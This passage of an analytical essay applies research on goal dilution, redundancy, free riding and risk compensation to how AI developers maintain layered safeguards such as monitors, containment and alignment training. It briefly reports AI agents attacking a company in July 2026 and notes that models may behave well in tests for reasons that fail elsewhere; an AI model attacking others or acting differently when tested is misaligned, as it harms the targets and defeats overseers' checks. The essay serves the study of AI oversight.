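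The experiment measured real decisions, so it is stronger evidence of behaviour than a questionnaire rating. But it measured only whether people joined, not how much they valued coffee compared with tea. The explanation also depends on people having to choose between means. A customer needs only one kind of drink to earn a stamp, while an AI developer normally runs all its safeguards at once. If the explanation is right, the effect should be weaker for safeguards that operate together, though the developer still has to choose which one to improve next.

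### Costs that make a means look stronger

Schumpe and colleagues reason that counterfinality should have the opposite effect to dilution. If linking a means to a second goal weakens its link to the first, then knowing that the means harms a second goal should strengthen its link to the first. A painful or inconvenient remedy would then seem more effective because of its drawbacks.

Schumpe and colleagues tested this idea in five studies. In one, 49 students read the label of a mouthwash meant to prevent sore throats. Half read that it would not burn, and the rest read a warning that it would. Students who read the warning expected more burning, and those who expected more burning thought the product worked better. The researchers repeated the comparison with 200 people online, using a mouthwash for bad breath. The burning version again seemed more effective, but the difference was small,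 with the label accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

The remaining studies show when the effect is likely to occur. Among 96 people with tattoos, those who remembered more pain thought getting tattooed had served their purpose better, though they may have been justifying the pain afterwards. In a study of 144 people, a fitness programme that sounded more painful also seemed more effective, but mainly to people who cared a lot about both fitness and comfort. In a final study, 203 people with tattoos reported how far getting tattooed had harmed some other goal, such as finding a job. On average, this harm was not significantly related to how effective they thought tattooing was. A relationship appeared only when Schumpe and colleagues took into account how important both goals were to each person, and this combination explained about 4 per cent of the variation.

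*Beyond Goal Commitment*, which Kruglanski co-wrote, reports that people who expect to reach a goal see counterfinal means (those that harm another goal) as less useful for it and multifinal means (those that also serve other goals) as more useful. Someone who thinks success is likely may see little reason to put up with a painful remedy.

### Predictions for the three layers

None of these experiments involved AI safeguards, so the following claims about the running example are predictions from the theory. If the developer has relied on monitoring alone and now adds containment, staff should rate the monitor as less effective, even if they can see that its test results haven't changed. Based on Study 5, they should also put less effort into it, and based on Study 6, the engineers who maintain it should enjoy the work less. A company-wide campaign about how good the new containment is should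 make these effects stronger, because Study 4 found that strengthening one means in people's minds weakened the others.

The effect should also depend on how much the layers differ. Adding a second, similar monitor should lower the first one's ratings only slightly, while adding containment, which works in a completely different way, should lower them more. This conflicts with the engineering advice to make layers dissimilar, because dissimilar layers may also lower one another's perceived usefulness the most.

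The conflict is not a good reason to choose similar layers. In Yang's tests, a pair of similar AI judges missed four times as many dangerous actions as a judge paired with fixed rules. Even if the similar pair suffered no dilution, neglect would have to quadruple the mixed pair's misses to cancel that advantage. If the mixed pair's errors stay independent, each layer would have to miss twice as many actions as before. Only severe dilution would do that, and a developer could check for it by testing each layer separately over time.

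The more-goals effect leads to a different prediction for alignment training. The training that discourages harmful behaviour may also make a model better at following instructions, which customers value. Staff might therefore think of it as a product feature and underrate it as a safeguard, compared with containment, which has only one purpose. A developer under commercial pressure might still prefer to fund alignment training because it also helps sales. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) argued that people with several active goals concentrate on the means that serve all of them, so they consider fewer means for any one goal.

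Counterfinality predicts that safeguards will look more effective when they get in people's way. An engineer who has to wait an hour for permission to connect a model to a new system may conclude that containment is very secure, when the delay only shows that approval is slow. A monitor that halts a lot of legitimate work may seem stronger than one that catches the same attacks with fewer interruptions. If the developer fixes the false alarms, staff could think less of the monitor even though it has improved. Schumpe and colleagues' results suggest that any such effect would be modest and confined to people who care about both safety and getting their work done.

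Adding layers could also weaken support for the burdensome ones by raising confidence. Kruglanski and colleagues found that having more means raises people's expectations of reaching the goal, and *Beyond Goal Commitment* links higher expectations to a lower opinion of counterfinal means (those that harm other goals). Together, these findings predict that a developer with many layers will become more confident about safety and then see its most burdensome safeguard as unnecessary. No experiment seems to have tested the two steps in sequence.

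Huang and Zhang's results are harder to apply because accident prevention has no end point. The closest equivalent to nearing the goal may be believing that a system is almost safe enough to release. If so, having several layers should motivate people when they start a safety programme, but could reduce their motivation to complete the existing layers shortly before a launch.

### Telling a mistake from a correct judgement

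A lower opinion of monitoring is sometimes justified. If containment already stops most attempts, improving the monitor further may be worth less, as in the earlier calculations. But it is a mistake to conclude that the monitor has become worse at catching the attempts that reach it, because adding another layer does not change its standalone strength.

The words "effective" and "useful" can each refer to several different quantities. Asked how useful a monitor is, one person may estimate how many attempts it would stop alone, another how much protection would be lost without it, and a third how much protection an improvement would add. One of these quantities can rise while another falls.

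| | Both layers miss the same 10 | The layers' misses are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that layer 1 stops alone | 90 | 90 |
| Attempts that get past both layers | 10 | 1 |
| Extra attempts that succeed if the developer removes layer 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Successful attempts avoided if layer 1 catches one more of the 10 it misses | 1 | 0.1 on average |

If a second layer is similar to layer 1 and misses the same attempts, layer 1 becomes redundant, but improving it is as valuable as before. If the second layer is dissimilar and its misses are independent, layer 1 is still worth keeping, but the value of improving it falls by nine-tenths. The finding that distinct means dilute one another more could therefore reflect either a mistake or sound judgement, depending on what people think they are rating. They are mistaken if they are rating each means' strength on its own, and they have the pattern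 backwards if they are rating how much they would lose by giving up one means. If they are rating the value of a further improvement, their ratings follow the right pattern.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would show two groups of safety engineers the same monitor and test results, but tell only one group that containment is also in place. Each engineer would estimate how many of 100 new attempts the monitor would stop with containment switched off. If both groups know the monitor will face the same attempts, and the group told about containment gives a lower estimate, the difference is a mistake. The engineers would then say how much they would pay for a specific improvement to the monitor, and the researchers could compare their answers with the correct value.

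Layers that work only as a pair, such as a monitor and an emergency shutdown, offer an even clearer comparison, because improving one makes the other more valuable. If engineers became less willing to pay for better monitoring after hearing that the shutdown had improved, the reason could not be that better monitoring had become less valuable. Dilution could explain the change if the engineers saw the two layers as means to the same goal.

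### From individual ratings to company budgets

Independent replications of the more-means experiments are hard to find. Kruglanski co-authored the studies by Zhang's and Bélanger's teams as well as his own, and he supervised *Diluting Identity*. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from several unconnected groups would be. There also seems to be no published test of whether adding a safeguard makes an organisation underrate its other safeguards and cut their funding.

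The closest large study inside an organisation is about motives rather than safeguards. *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) examined more than 10,000 cadets at the US Army's officer academy over a decade. Cadets whose motives concerned military service itself were more likely to become officers, serve beyond the minimum period and win early promotion. This advantage was smaller among those who also saw service as a way to get something else. The pattern resembles the more-goals effect, since the cadets had several reasons for one activity. It also concerns careers, where far more is at stake than in a choice of mouthwash. But the study did not assign motives at random or vary the number of means to a goal.

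Companies also make decisions differently from the participants in these experiments. A developer can test its monitor, and a manager who sees that it caught 85 of 100 attempts has less need to rely on impressions. Dilution should therefore matter most for layers that are hard to test. In the running example, that may be alignment training, since a model could behave well in a test for reasons that wouldn't hold elsewhere.

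The division of work could weaken dilution or concentrate it among senior managers. The engineers who maintain the monitor may think about little else, so they still see it as the main means to the goal and have good reason to defend its budget. Senior managers consider all the layers together when they set budgets. If dilution affects budgets, it probably does so through the managers' judgement, though the monitoring team's objections may offset some of the effect. An experiment on engineers alone could therefore miss dilution's effect on managers' budget decisions.

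Psychological effects other than dilution can produce similar changes in investment. Schroeder and Fishbach (2015), reviewing research on motivation in organisations, note that positive feedback can lead people to put in less effort. A good test result for containment might therefore lead staff to work less on monitoring because they feel they have made progress, even if they think the monitor is as effective as before. To attribute the drop to dilution, researchers would have to ask staff how effective they think the monitor is, as well as measure how much work they put into it.

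There is also evidence that people hold on to the means they already have. Columbia Business School describes a series of studies, covering areas such as healthy eating and investing, in which people who had made progress with one method were less likely to adopt better ones later. The effect was stronger when the goal was a number, probably because people could easily see their progress. A developer that measures its safety by the number of attacks its monitor blocks might therefore keep improving the monitor and be slow to adopt containment, even if containment would prevent more harm. Containment, the newer layer, would then get too little investment. Dilution predicts that the older layer loses support, so a researcher who looked only at monitoring budgets could mistake this attachment to the monitor for an absence of dilution.

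## How shared responsibility weakens the effort behind each layer

Different people usually look after different layers. A developer might have one team for containment and another for monitoring, and each team knows that the other guards against the same harm. The monitoring engineers could judge their monitor correctly and still put less work into it, because they do all of that work while much of the benefit goes to others, and the harm may not happen even if they do less. Economists call this reliance on other people's effort free riding.

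### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more security guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could produce less security, for three reasons:

- Common-mode error: an added component can itself make all the others fail. Every new guard, for instance, is another person who might be working for the attackers.
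- Social shirking: people become less reliable when they believe that someone else will take up the slack.
- Overcompensation: managers who feel safer take on more dangerous work.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan accepts that leaders have to be seen to act after a disaster, which makes hiring guards tempting even when nobody knows whether it will help.

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long extracts from the article, including Sagan's comparison with jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine fails on 1 per cent of flights (an invented figure), an aircraft is lost on 1 per cent of flights with one engine, 0.8 per cent with two, and 1.2 per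 cent with three. Guards also pose a risk. According to a database cited in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, they committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry.

Sagan thinks engineers overlook shirking because most backup systems are machines, which, unlike people, aren't aware of each other. His example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the two rubber rings sealing a rocket joint. Four managers at the rocket's manufacturer had wanted to postpone the launch but changed their minds when an official reminded them that the second ring would seal the joint if the first leaked.

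### How quickly do guards lose effectiveness?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect one another's performance but pointed out that nobody had measured by how much. In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. Bunn compared this with three other assumptions. In two of them, each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. In the third, a lone guard at a large site is only 10 per cent effective, but each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, after which effectiveness slowly declines.

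The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption, if guards succeed or fail independently.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

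Bunn finds multiplication more plausible than subtraction because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think individual guards become useless. This is weak evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that managers add guards without knowing whether adding them works.

Bunn also gave reasons why guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some guards at US nuclear plants had told a watchdog group that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people at every critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor to act. It is also less vulnerable to a single traitor, who would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers but not among twenty.

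Bunn also described how expanding a guard force can reduce the investment in each guard, even when no one shirks. A plant that must add guards quickly may make existing guards work longer hours, rush background checks and training, or hold down pay to protect its profits. Bunn cited some evidence that all three were happening at US plants after regulators ordered tighter security.

To settle the matter, Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear facilities already stage. However, the guards know when a test is taking place, so they are least likely to shirk when someone is measuring them. In CISAC's *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

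### A simulation of the three mechanisms

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation. In the simulation, administrators hire guards whenever security seems too low. They start with eight guards but need ten, new guards take about three months to arrive, and perceptions of security lag about six months behind reality. Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms separately and together.

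Only common-mode error made the system backfire. As the guard force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it, attackers found it easier to plant people inside. Security fell, so the administrators hired more guards, which stretched supervision further. Neither social shirking nor overcompensation backfired on its own. Social shirking wasted money and worsened the damage from common-mode error. Overcompensation led managers to take on risky projects until security was barely adequate, so a few infiltrators could make the system fail. The remedy that worked in the simulation was to expand supervision along with the guard force. An AI developer could have the same problem if it added AI monitors faster than its staff could check whether the monitors were trustworthy.

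The finding about shirking depends on how Ghaffarzadegan modelled it, using assumed figures because there were no data on real guards. Each guard's effectiveness falls to 70 per cent when there are 20 per cent more guards than needed and to 60 per cent when there are 50 per cent more, but never below 55 per cent. Twelve guards therefore do the work of 8.4, fifteen do the work of nine, and it takes between 17 and 18 to match the original ten. The simulated administrators keep hiring until they make up the loss, so the result looks like inefficiency. But an organisation that went from ten guards to twelve and stopped there would be less secure than before.

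Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Apostolakis, another of Sagan's critics, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. The same doubt applies to some AI safeguards. A second engineer who reads activity logs may be a backup for the first, or may be reading logs that the first never had time to open.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Even diligent people with good judgement can shirk. Suppose n engineers all receive an alert that might signal a dangerous action by an AI model. Any one of them can prevent the harm by investigating, at a loss of c in time and trouble to that person. Prevention is worth b to each of them, and b is greater than c. Each wants the alert investigated but would prefer that someone else do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

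Let q be the probability that any given engineer ignores the alert. An engineer who investigates gets b − c for certain. An engineer who ignores it gets b only if at least one of the others investigates, which is worth b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average. If the first amount were larger, everyone would investigate, and if the second were larger, nobody would. For engineers to act only some of the time, the two must be equal:

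b − c = b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

Each engineer therefore ignores the alert with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n ignore it is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). A lone engineer has nobody to rely on, so they always investigate. The next table assumes that the burden of investigating is a tenth of the benefit of prevention (c/b = 0.1).

| Engineers | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act |
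|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% | 2.3 |

As the group grows, total effort rises, but so does the chance that nobody acts. Because the engineers do not coordinate, several may investigate one alert while nobody investigates another. A company that counted only the hours its staff spent on alerts would mistake the extra effort for an improvement.

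These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The engineers are identical, know c and b, decide once and simultaneously, cannot communicate, and care only about their own costs and benefits. The calculation also assumes that one person's action is enough. If each of five engineers instead counted the benefit to all five, c/b would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, and the chance that nobody acts would fall from 5.6 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

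The calculation also covers only the outcome in which everyone behaves alike. There are other stable outcomes in which one particular engineer always investigates and the rest never do. A company can easily produce one of these by naming the person on duty. The dilemma is therefore most worrying where responsibility crosses team boundaries, because an alert that concerns both containment and monitoring may have no obvious owner.

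### When people choose how much care to take

*The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) models a disaster that happens only if an automatic safeguard fails and everyone in a group also misses the problem. Each person chooses how much care to take. More care takes more effort, and everyone suffers the same loss if the disaster occurs. When everyone takes the same level of care, adding a person or improving the automatic safeguard makes each person less careful. The overall risk of disaster can rise or fall.

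A short calculation shows why. Let P be the probability of disaster, and let s be the share of a person's remaining chance of missing the problem that one more unit of care would remove. That unit reduces the person's expected loss by P × D × s. People stop adding care when this equals the cost of the unit, which is 1, so

P = 1 / (D × s)

Adding people changes the risk only if it changes s, which also determined how much protection remained when a single developer gained a free second layer. The table below assumes a loss of 1,000 to each person and no automatic safeguard.

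| Chance that a person taking care x misses the problem | Risk with 1 person | With 2 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1+x) | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.0032 |
| e^(−x) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 − x, with x at most 1 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.00018 |

As in the single-developer case, redundancy helps in the first row but not in the second. In the second row, five people together take exactly as much care as one would alone. The third row is the volunteer's dilemma, where x is the chance of acting, and each person added beyond the first makes disaster more likely. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) derived an equivalent condition for a team that watches a system for errors.

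Benoît and Dubra also construct a case between these extremes, in which the safest number of people is five. The chance that everyone misses the problem falls from 25 per cent with one person to about 1.7 per cent with five, then rises towards 2 per cent as the group grows without limit. In this example, having too few people is much more dangerous than having too many.

Making an automatic safeguard more reliable can increase the risk of an accident. In another example, the least reliable one on offer gives the lowest risk. Suppose two people each put in effort x, miss the problem with probability 1 − x, and lose 10 if disaster strikes. Without automation, each misses one time in ten, and the risk is 1 per cent. With an automatic safeguard that works half the time, each person relaxes until they miss one time in five, and the risk doubles to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. The two people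 are no better off, because the larger expected loss exactly cancels the effort each saves.

All of this assumes that each person bears a loss of D and cannot see how careful the others are. An employee who stands to lose only a job will usually take too little care, like a developer that ignores outsiders' losses. But managers can prevent much of the slackening if they can measure and reward each person's care.

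### How the efforts combine

Free riding also depends on how individual efforts add up to protection. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases:

- total effort, where reliability depends on the sum of everyone's work, such as the hours that staff spend reading logs;
- weakest link, where it depends on the least careful person, as when each team guards a separate route out of the system;
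- best shot, where it depends on the most careful one, as when several teams hunt for the same flaw and one discovery is enough.

In the total-effort case, free riding can be extreme if some people gain more than others per unit of effort. The person who gains the most per unit works until another unit is no longer worthwhile, and by then nobody else has a reason to contribute. In the weakest-link case, nobody can free ride on others' effort, but a single negligent team leaves the others with no reason to be more careful than that team.

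*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* extends such games by letting people choose between paying for shared protection and insuring themselves against loss. Inside a company, a team might similarly insure itself with paperwork that protects it from blame, which could take effort away from strengthening the shared layers.

People who look after safeguards may also disagree with their superiors about the goal. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studies a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort, and their goals may differ from the leader's. Earlier work had treated their behaviour as fixed. A second agency should be most useful when the leader cannot rely on the first to pursue the goal at all. If the first is already committed, a second may only give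 it a reason to relax. By the same reasoning, a second, independent monitoring team probably helps a developer more when the first monitor is run by a product team that dislikes the interruptions it causes than when the first team is already devoted to safety.

### Experiments with shared monitoring

Linda Skitka and colleagues tested paired monitoring in 2000. As Benoît and Dubra describe the experiment, participants worked alone or in crews of two in simulated cockpits, with automated monitoring aids that sometimes failed. The crews detected system irregularities at essentially the same rate as the people working alone.

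This null result counts against relying on a second person to catch what the first misses, but it does not prove shirking. Suppose one person working alone detects 60 per cent of irregularities. Two such people should detect 84 per cent if their misses are independent. If they still detect only 60 per cent, one possibility is that each makes less effort and now detects just 37 per cent. Another is that both work as hard as before but miss the same irregularities. Researchers could tell the two apart by recording which instruments each crew member checked. Shirking calls for clearer individual responsibility, while overlapping misses call for a second person who looks at different evidence.

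Evidence on people working with machines is also mixed. In another experiment by Skitka's team, participants with an automated aid were less reliable at detecting errors, as the free-riding model predicts. The model does not predict what Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993, that performance depended on whether the automation's reliability varied, not on how high it was. But they had not told participants how reliable the automation was, so participants could hardly have adjusted their effort to it precisely.

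Psychologists have found that people tend to work less hard in groups than alone. Benoît and Dubra list explanations including that group members expect to be evaluated less as individuals and that they match the lower effort they expect from others. Experiments have had mixed results on whether larger groups are less likely to respond when one person's action would be enough.

Real failures are harder to interpret. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, a fault that more than 100 reviewers had missed. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that they missed it partly because there were so many of them, and concludes that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching it. He has no smaller review to compare it with. It is also hard to stay alert for rare emergencies, so people can miss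 things even when they have no colleagues or other safeguards to rely on. Benoît and Dubra cite a study of 500 swimming pools in which only 43 per cent of lifeguards spotted a submerged mannequin within 30 seconds.

### Outside funders and company budgets

Charities and governments also pay for AI safety research, and a company can free ride on them. Suppose a company funds safety for commercial reasons, such as protecting its brand and avoiding lawsuits. It spends until another dollar on safety brings in no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If that point comes at $10 million a year for monitoring research, and a charity pays for $3 million of the same research and publishes the results, the company can cut its own spending to $7 million. Monitoring is then no stronger than before, and the charity has in effect given the company $3 million to spend on something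 else. Several companies may save money from the same published result.

A related argument is that an outsider who helps prevent accidents might reduce later effort on safety. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. In July 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this seems to have given developers stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. As that effort reduces accidents, awareness fades and effort falls again. Taken to its conclusion, the argument is that developers should delay containment and monitoring until their models are dangerous enough to need them, so that people see the early failures.

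Even on its own terms, the argument has exceptions:

- Companies have little commercial reason to fund some work, such as policy advocacy, methods for verifying an international treaty, or ambitious alignment research that may pay off only years from now. Outside money for this work replaces little or nothing.
- Researchers who care about catastrophic risk may do the same job better than a company otherwise would, and may stop it from hiding problems instead of fixing them.
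- Some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interest requires, or put the money they save to good use.
- Once a model could take control of critical systems unless restrained, the first visible failure might be the catastrophe itself, so containment and monitoring have to be in place beforehand.

The claim that outside money achieves nothing assumes that it buys exactly what the company would have bought. When it pays for a separate layer, some of the added protection may remain even after the company cuts its own spending. In the earlier 1/(1+x) example, about three-quarters of the reduction in risk remained, though in the e^(−x) example none did. Outside work can also raise company spending. A test showing that a monitor misses half of all attacks gives the company a commercial reason to repair it. A company short of skilled staff may be unable to do the work at any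 price until later, and outside research then provides protection in the meantime. There seems to be no published estimate of how much company safety spending falls for each dollar that outsiders contribute.

The claim that awareness fades has better support. In another part of their paper, Benoît and Dubra show that a period without accidents lowers people's estimate of the risk and, under plausible conditions, the care they take. The effect is strongest when people based their first estimate on little evidence. Suppose an expert has seen 10 incidents in 100 months and an operator has seen 1 in 10 months, so both put the risk at 10 per cent a month. After 40 months without an incident, the expert's estimate falls to about 7 per cent and the operator's to 2 per cent. Benoît and Dubra point to the 24 successful shuttle launches before the Challenger disaster, during which safety standards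 gradually slipped. A lower estimate is correct, however, if the safeguards have made the system safer and people keep them in place.

Their work gives less reason to trust that governments will respond before a disaster. If a politician prepares for an unlikely disaster, it probably won't happen before the next election, and voters may conclude that the preparations were a mistake. Before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, most experts thought that New Orleans needed better flood defences. But based on the historical record, the chance of a hurricane in the strongest category was only 2.4 per cent over four years, so neglecting the defences would probably help a politician stay in office.

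Safeguards also differ in whether they leave a record of the incidents they prevent. Containment may block a harmful action without anyone noticing, but a monitor can stop the action and record it. A developer willing to publish that record can warn others of the danger without anyone being harmed, so the case for letting small incidents happen is much weaker for monitoring than for containment. Letting them happen also requires the developer to know that a failure will stay small, which is hard to judge with a new model.

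Alarm does not guarantee useful effort either. The attacks of 2001 raised awareness of nuclear terrorism as much as any warning could, and plants responded by hiring in a hurry and relying on overtired guards, as Bunn described.

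## What people do after a safeguard is added

A developer that keeps every older layer at full strength can still lose much of the benefit of a new one if it responds by doing something more dangerous. This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk, or fewer other precautions, in response to an added safeguard. One example is Sagan's overcompensation, in which managers who feel safer take on riskier work. Researchers have looked for risk compensation mainly on roads and in homes.

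### How protection turns into risk

Risk compensation happens in steps. People notice the new protection, see the activity as less dangerous, and then take more risk or drop another precaution. For example, a driver with better brakes might follow the car ahead more closely, or a parent might leave a child-resistant medicine bottle within reach. The sequence can stop at any step. A driver who has never heard of an energy-absorbing steering column can't react to it, and one who knows about it may not want to drive faster.

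People may take a little more risk after a safeguard is added, or a lot more. Suppose a device would reduce injuries from 100 a year to 80 if everybody behaved as before. If people take more risk and injuries fall only to 90, the offset is partial. If injuries stay at 100, the offset is full, and if they rise to 110, the device has backfired.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes a driver who trades safety against "driving intensity", which includes speeding, tailgating and taking chances at junctions. An airbag makes injury less likely at any given speed, so the driver gives up less safety by driving more intensely. The paper points out that the driver's response could range from driving no more intensely to driving so much more intensely that injuries become more likely than before, so only data can show which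 happens.

The same trade-off applies to a developer deciding how much access to give an AI model. Let s be the amount of access, V(s) its benefit to the developer, and a the expected loss per unit of access. The developer chooses s to maximise

V(s) − a × s

It therefore extends access until the benefit of one more unit falls to a. Suppose a new safeguard halves a, from 1 to 0.5. The table shows the result for three invented benefit formulas, where C is a ceiling that the benefit approaches but never reaches.

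| Benefit of access, V(s) | Access before | Access after | Expected loss before | Expected loss after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C − 100/s | 10 | 14.1 | 10 | 7.1 | partial offset |
| 10 × ln(s) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | full offset |
| 2 × √(10s) | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20 | backfire |

If access had stayed at 10, the expected loss would have fallen to 5 in every case. How much of that reduction remains depends on how quickly the benefit of extra access shrinks. When the benefit has a ceiling, the developer soon gains little from adding more access. With the square-root formula, extra access remains valuable enough that the developer quadruples it, and the expected loss rises to twice its level before the safeguard.

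The developer is better off in all three cases, even when the safeguard backfires, because the extra benefit exceeds the extra loss. If the developer bears the whole loss, there is nothing wrong with its choice, just as a driver may sensibly prefer a quicker journey to a safer one. The choice becomes a problem when other people bear the loss, as pedestrians do when drivers speed up.

### Car safety rules

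In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without these features. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and found no difference from the actual number. Fewer car occupants seemed to have died, but more pedestrians had, and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the added protection.

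Peltzman's result depended on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody could observe. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations behind that estimate and found them unstable. It also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data. In that analysis, the rules appeared to have saved many lives, with little or no sign of offsetting. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits seemed to be much larger.

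If seat belts make drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, because a belt in someone else's car does nothing to protect them. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, examined data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. Cars built to the federal standards were involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, and in far fewer occupant deaths. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years.

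Seat-belt laws allow a better comparison, since US states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced total road deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belted drivers compensate by driving less carefully. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data, which had ended in 1997, to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9 per cent fall in deaths among car occupants. In the main estimates, deaths among people outside the car did not change.

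Some of the alternative calculations by Anderson and colleagues suggest compensation. When they gave more weight to populous states, three of four versions showed more deaths outside the car after states strengthened an existing belt law. Death counts could also miss some compensation, because drivers could take extra risks that cause only minor accidents. Still, car occupants clearly became safer after belt laws, which rules out anything like the full offset that Peltzman reported, at least for them.

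Peltzman has since criticized the quality of his original work, though not the idea behind it. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman and Strong call the work "primitive" and say an undergraduate who submitted it today would have to redo it. They say the remaining argument is about how large the response is in particular cases.

#### Who chooses the safer car

Winston and colleagues identified a problem with national and state figures. If careful drivers are the first to buy cars with airbags, those cars will have fewer serious accidents even if airbags do nothing. Similarly, the most careful AI developers may be the first to add a safeguard, which would make it look more effective than it is.

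Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag. They used insurance discounts and previous ownership of such cars to separate the device's effect from differences between the drivers who bought it and those who didn't. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

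The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The best estimate was that airbags reduced evident injuries by about 20 per cent, but the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and the margin of error ran from a roughly 70 per cent reduction to a roughly 30 per cent increase. Government engineers had forecast that early airbags would cut injuries by 20 per cent if people drove as before, so the result is as consistent with drivers not changing their behaviour as it is with riskier driving cancelling the airbags' entire benefit. Direct observation of driving is more convincing, and Winston and colleagues cite research in which taxi drivers with antilock brakes left shorter gaps to the vehicle in front.

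The response seems to have been larger in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. They responded more to changes that made a crash easier to survive. By analogy, a safeguard that limits the damage from an AI accident, such as offline backups, might encourage more risk-taking than one that makes the accident less likely.

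### Medicine caps and the precautions they replaced

Research on cars is mostly about extra risk-taking. Child-resistant medicine caps bear more directly on whether one safeguard displaces another, because parents already had their own precaution of keeping medicine closed and out of reach.

In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi reported in 1984 that the rule had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that the rate at which children swallowed painkillers in general had risen since it took effect. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he found no downward shift in poisonings from products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. He attributed the pattern partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents became less careful.

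Childproof caps could have failed for two reasons. Some parents found them hard to open and left them off, which they could do without thinking the medicine was any less dangerous. Others may have believed the bottles were childproof and stopped putting them away. Only the second is risk compensation. An easier cap would help the first group, but the second needed to know that children could still open the bottles. An AI company could face both problems if some engineers bypass containment because getting permission takes too long, and others grant permissions freely because they trust containment to limit the damage.

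The poisonings from unprotected products are especially relevant to layered safeguards. Parents seem to have become less careful with all their medicines, although only some of the bottles had become safer. Likewise, staff who get used to strong containment on one project might become careless about permissions on another project that has no containment. Comparing each project before and after it received containment would miss this harm, because the second project never received any.

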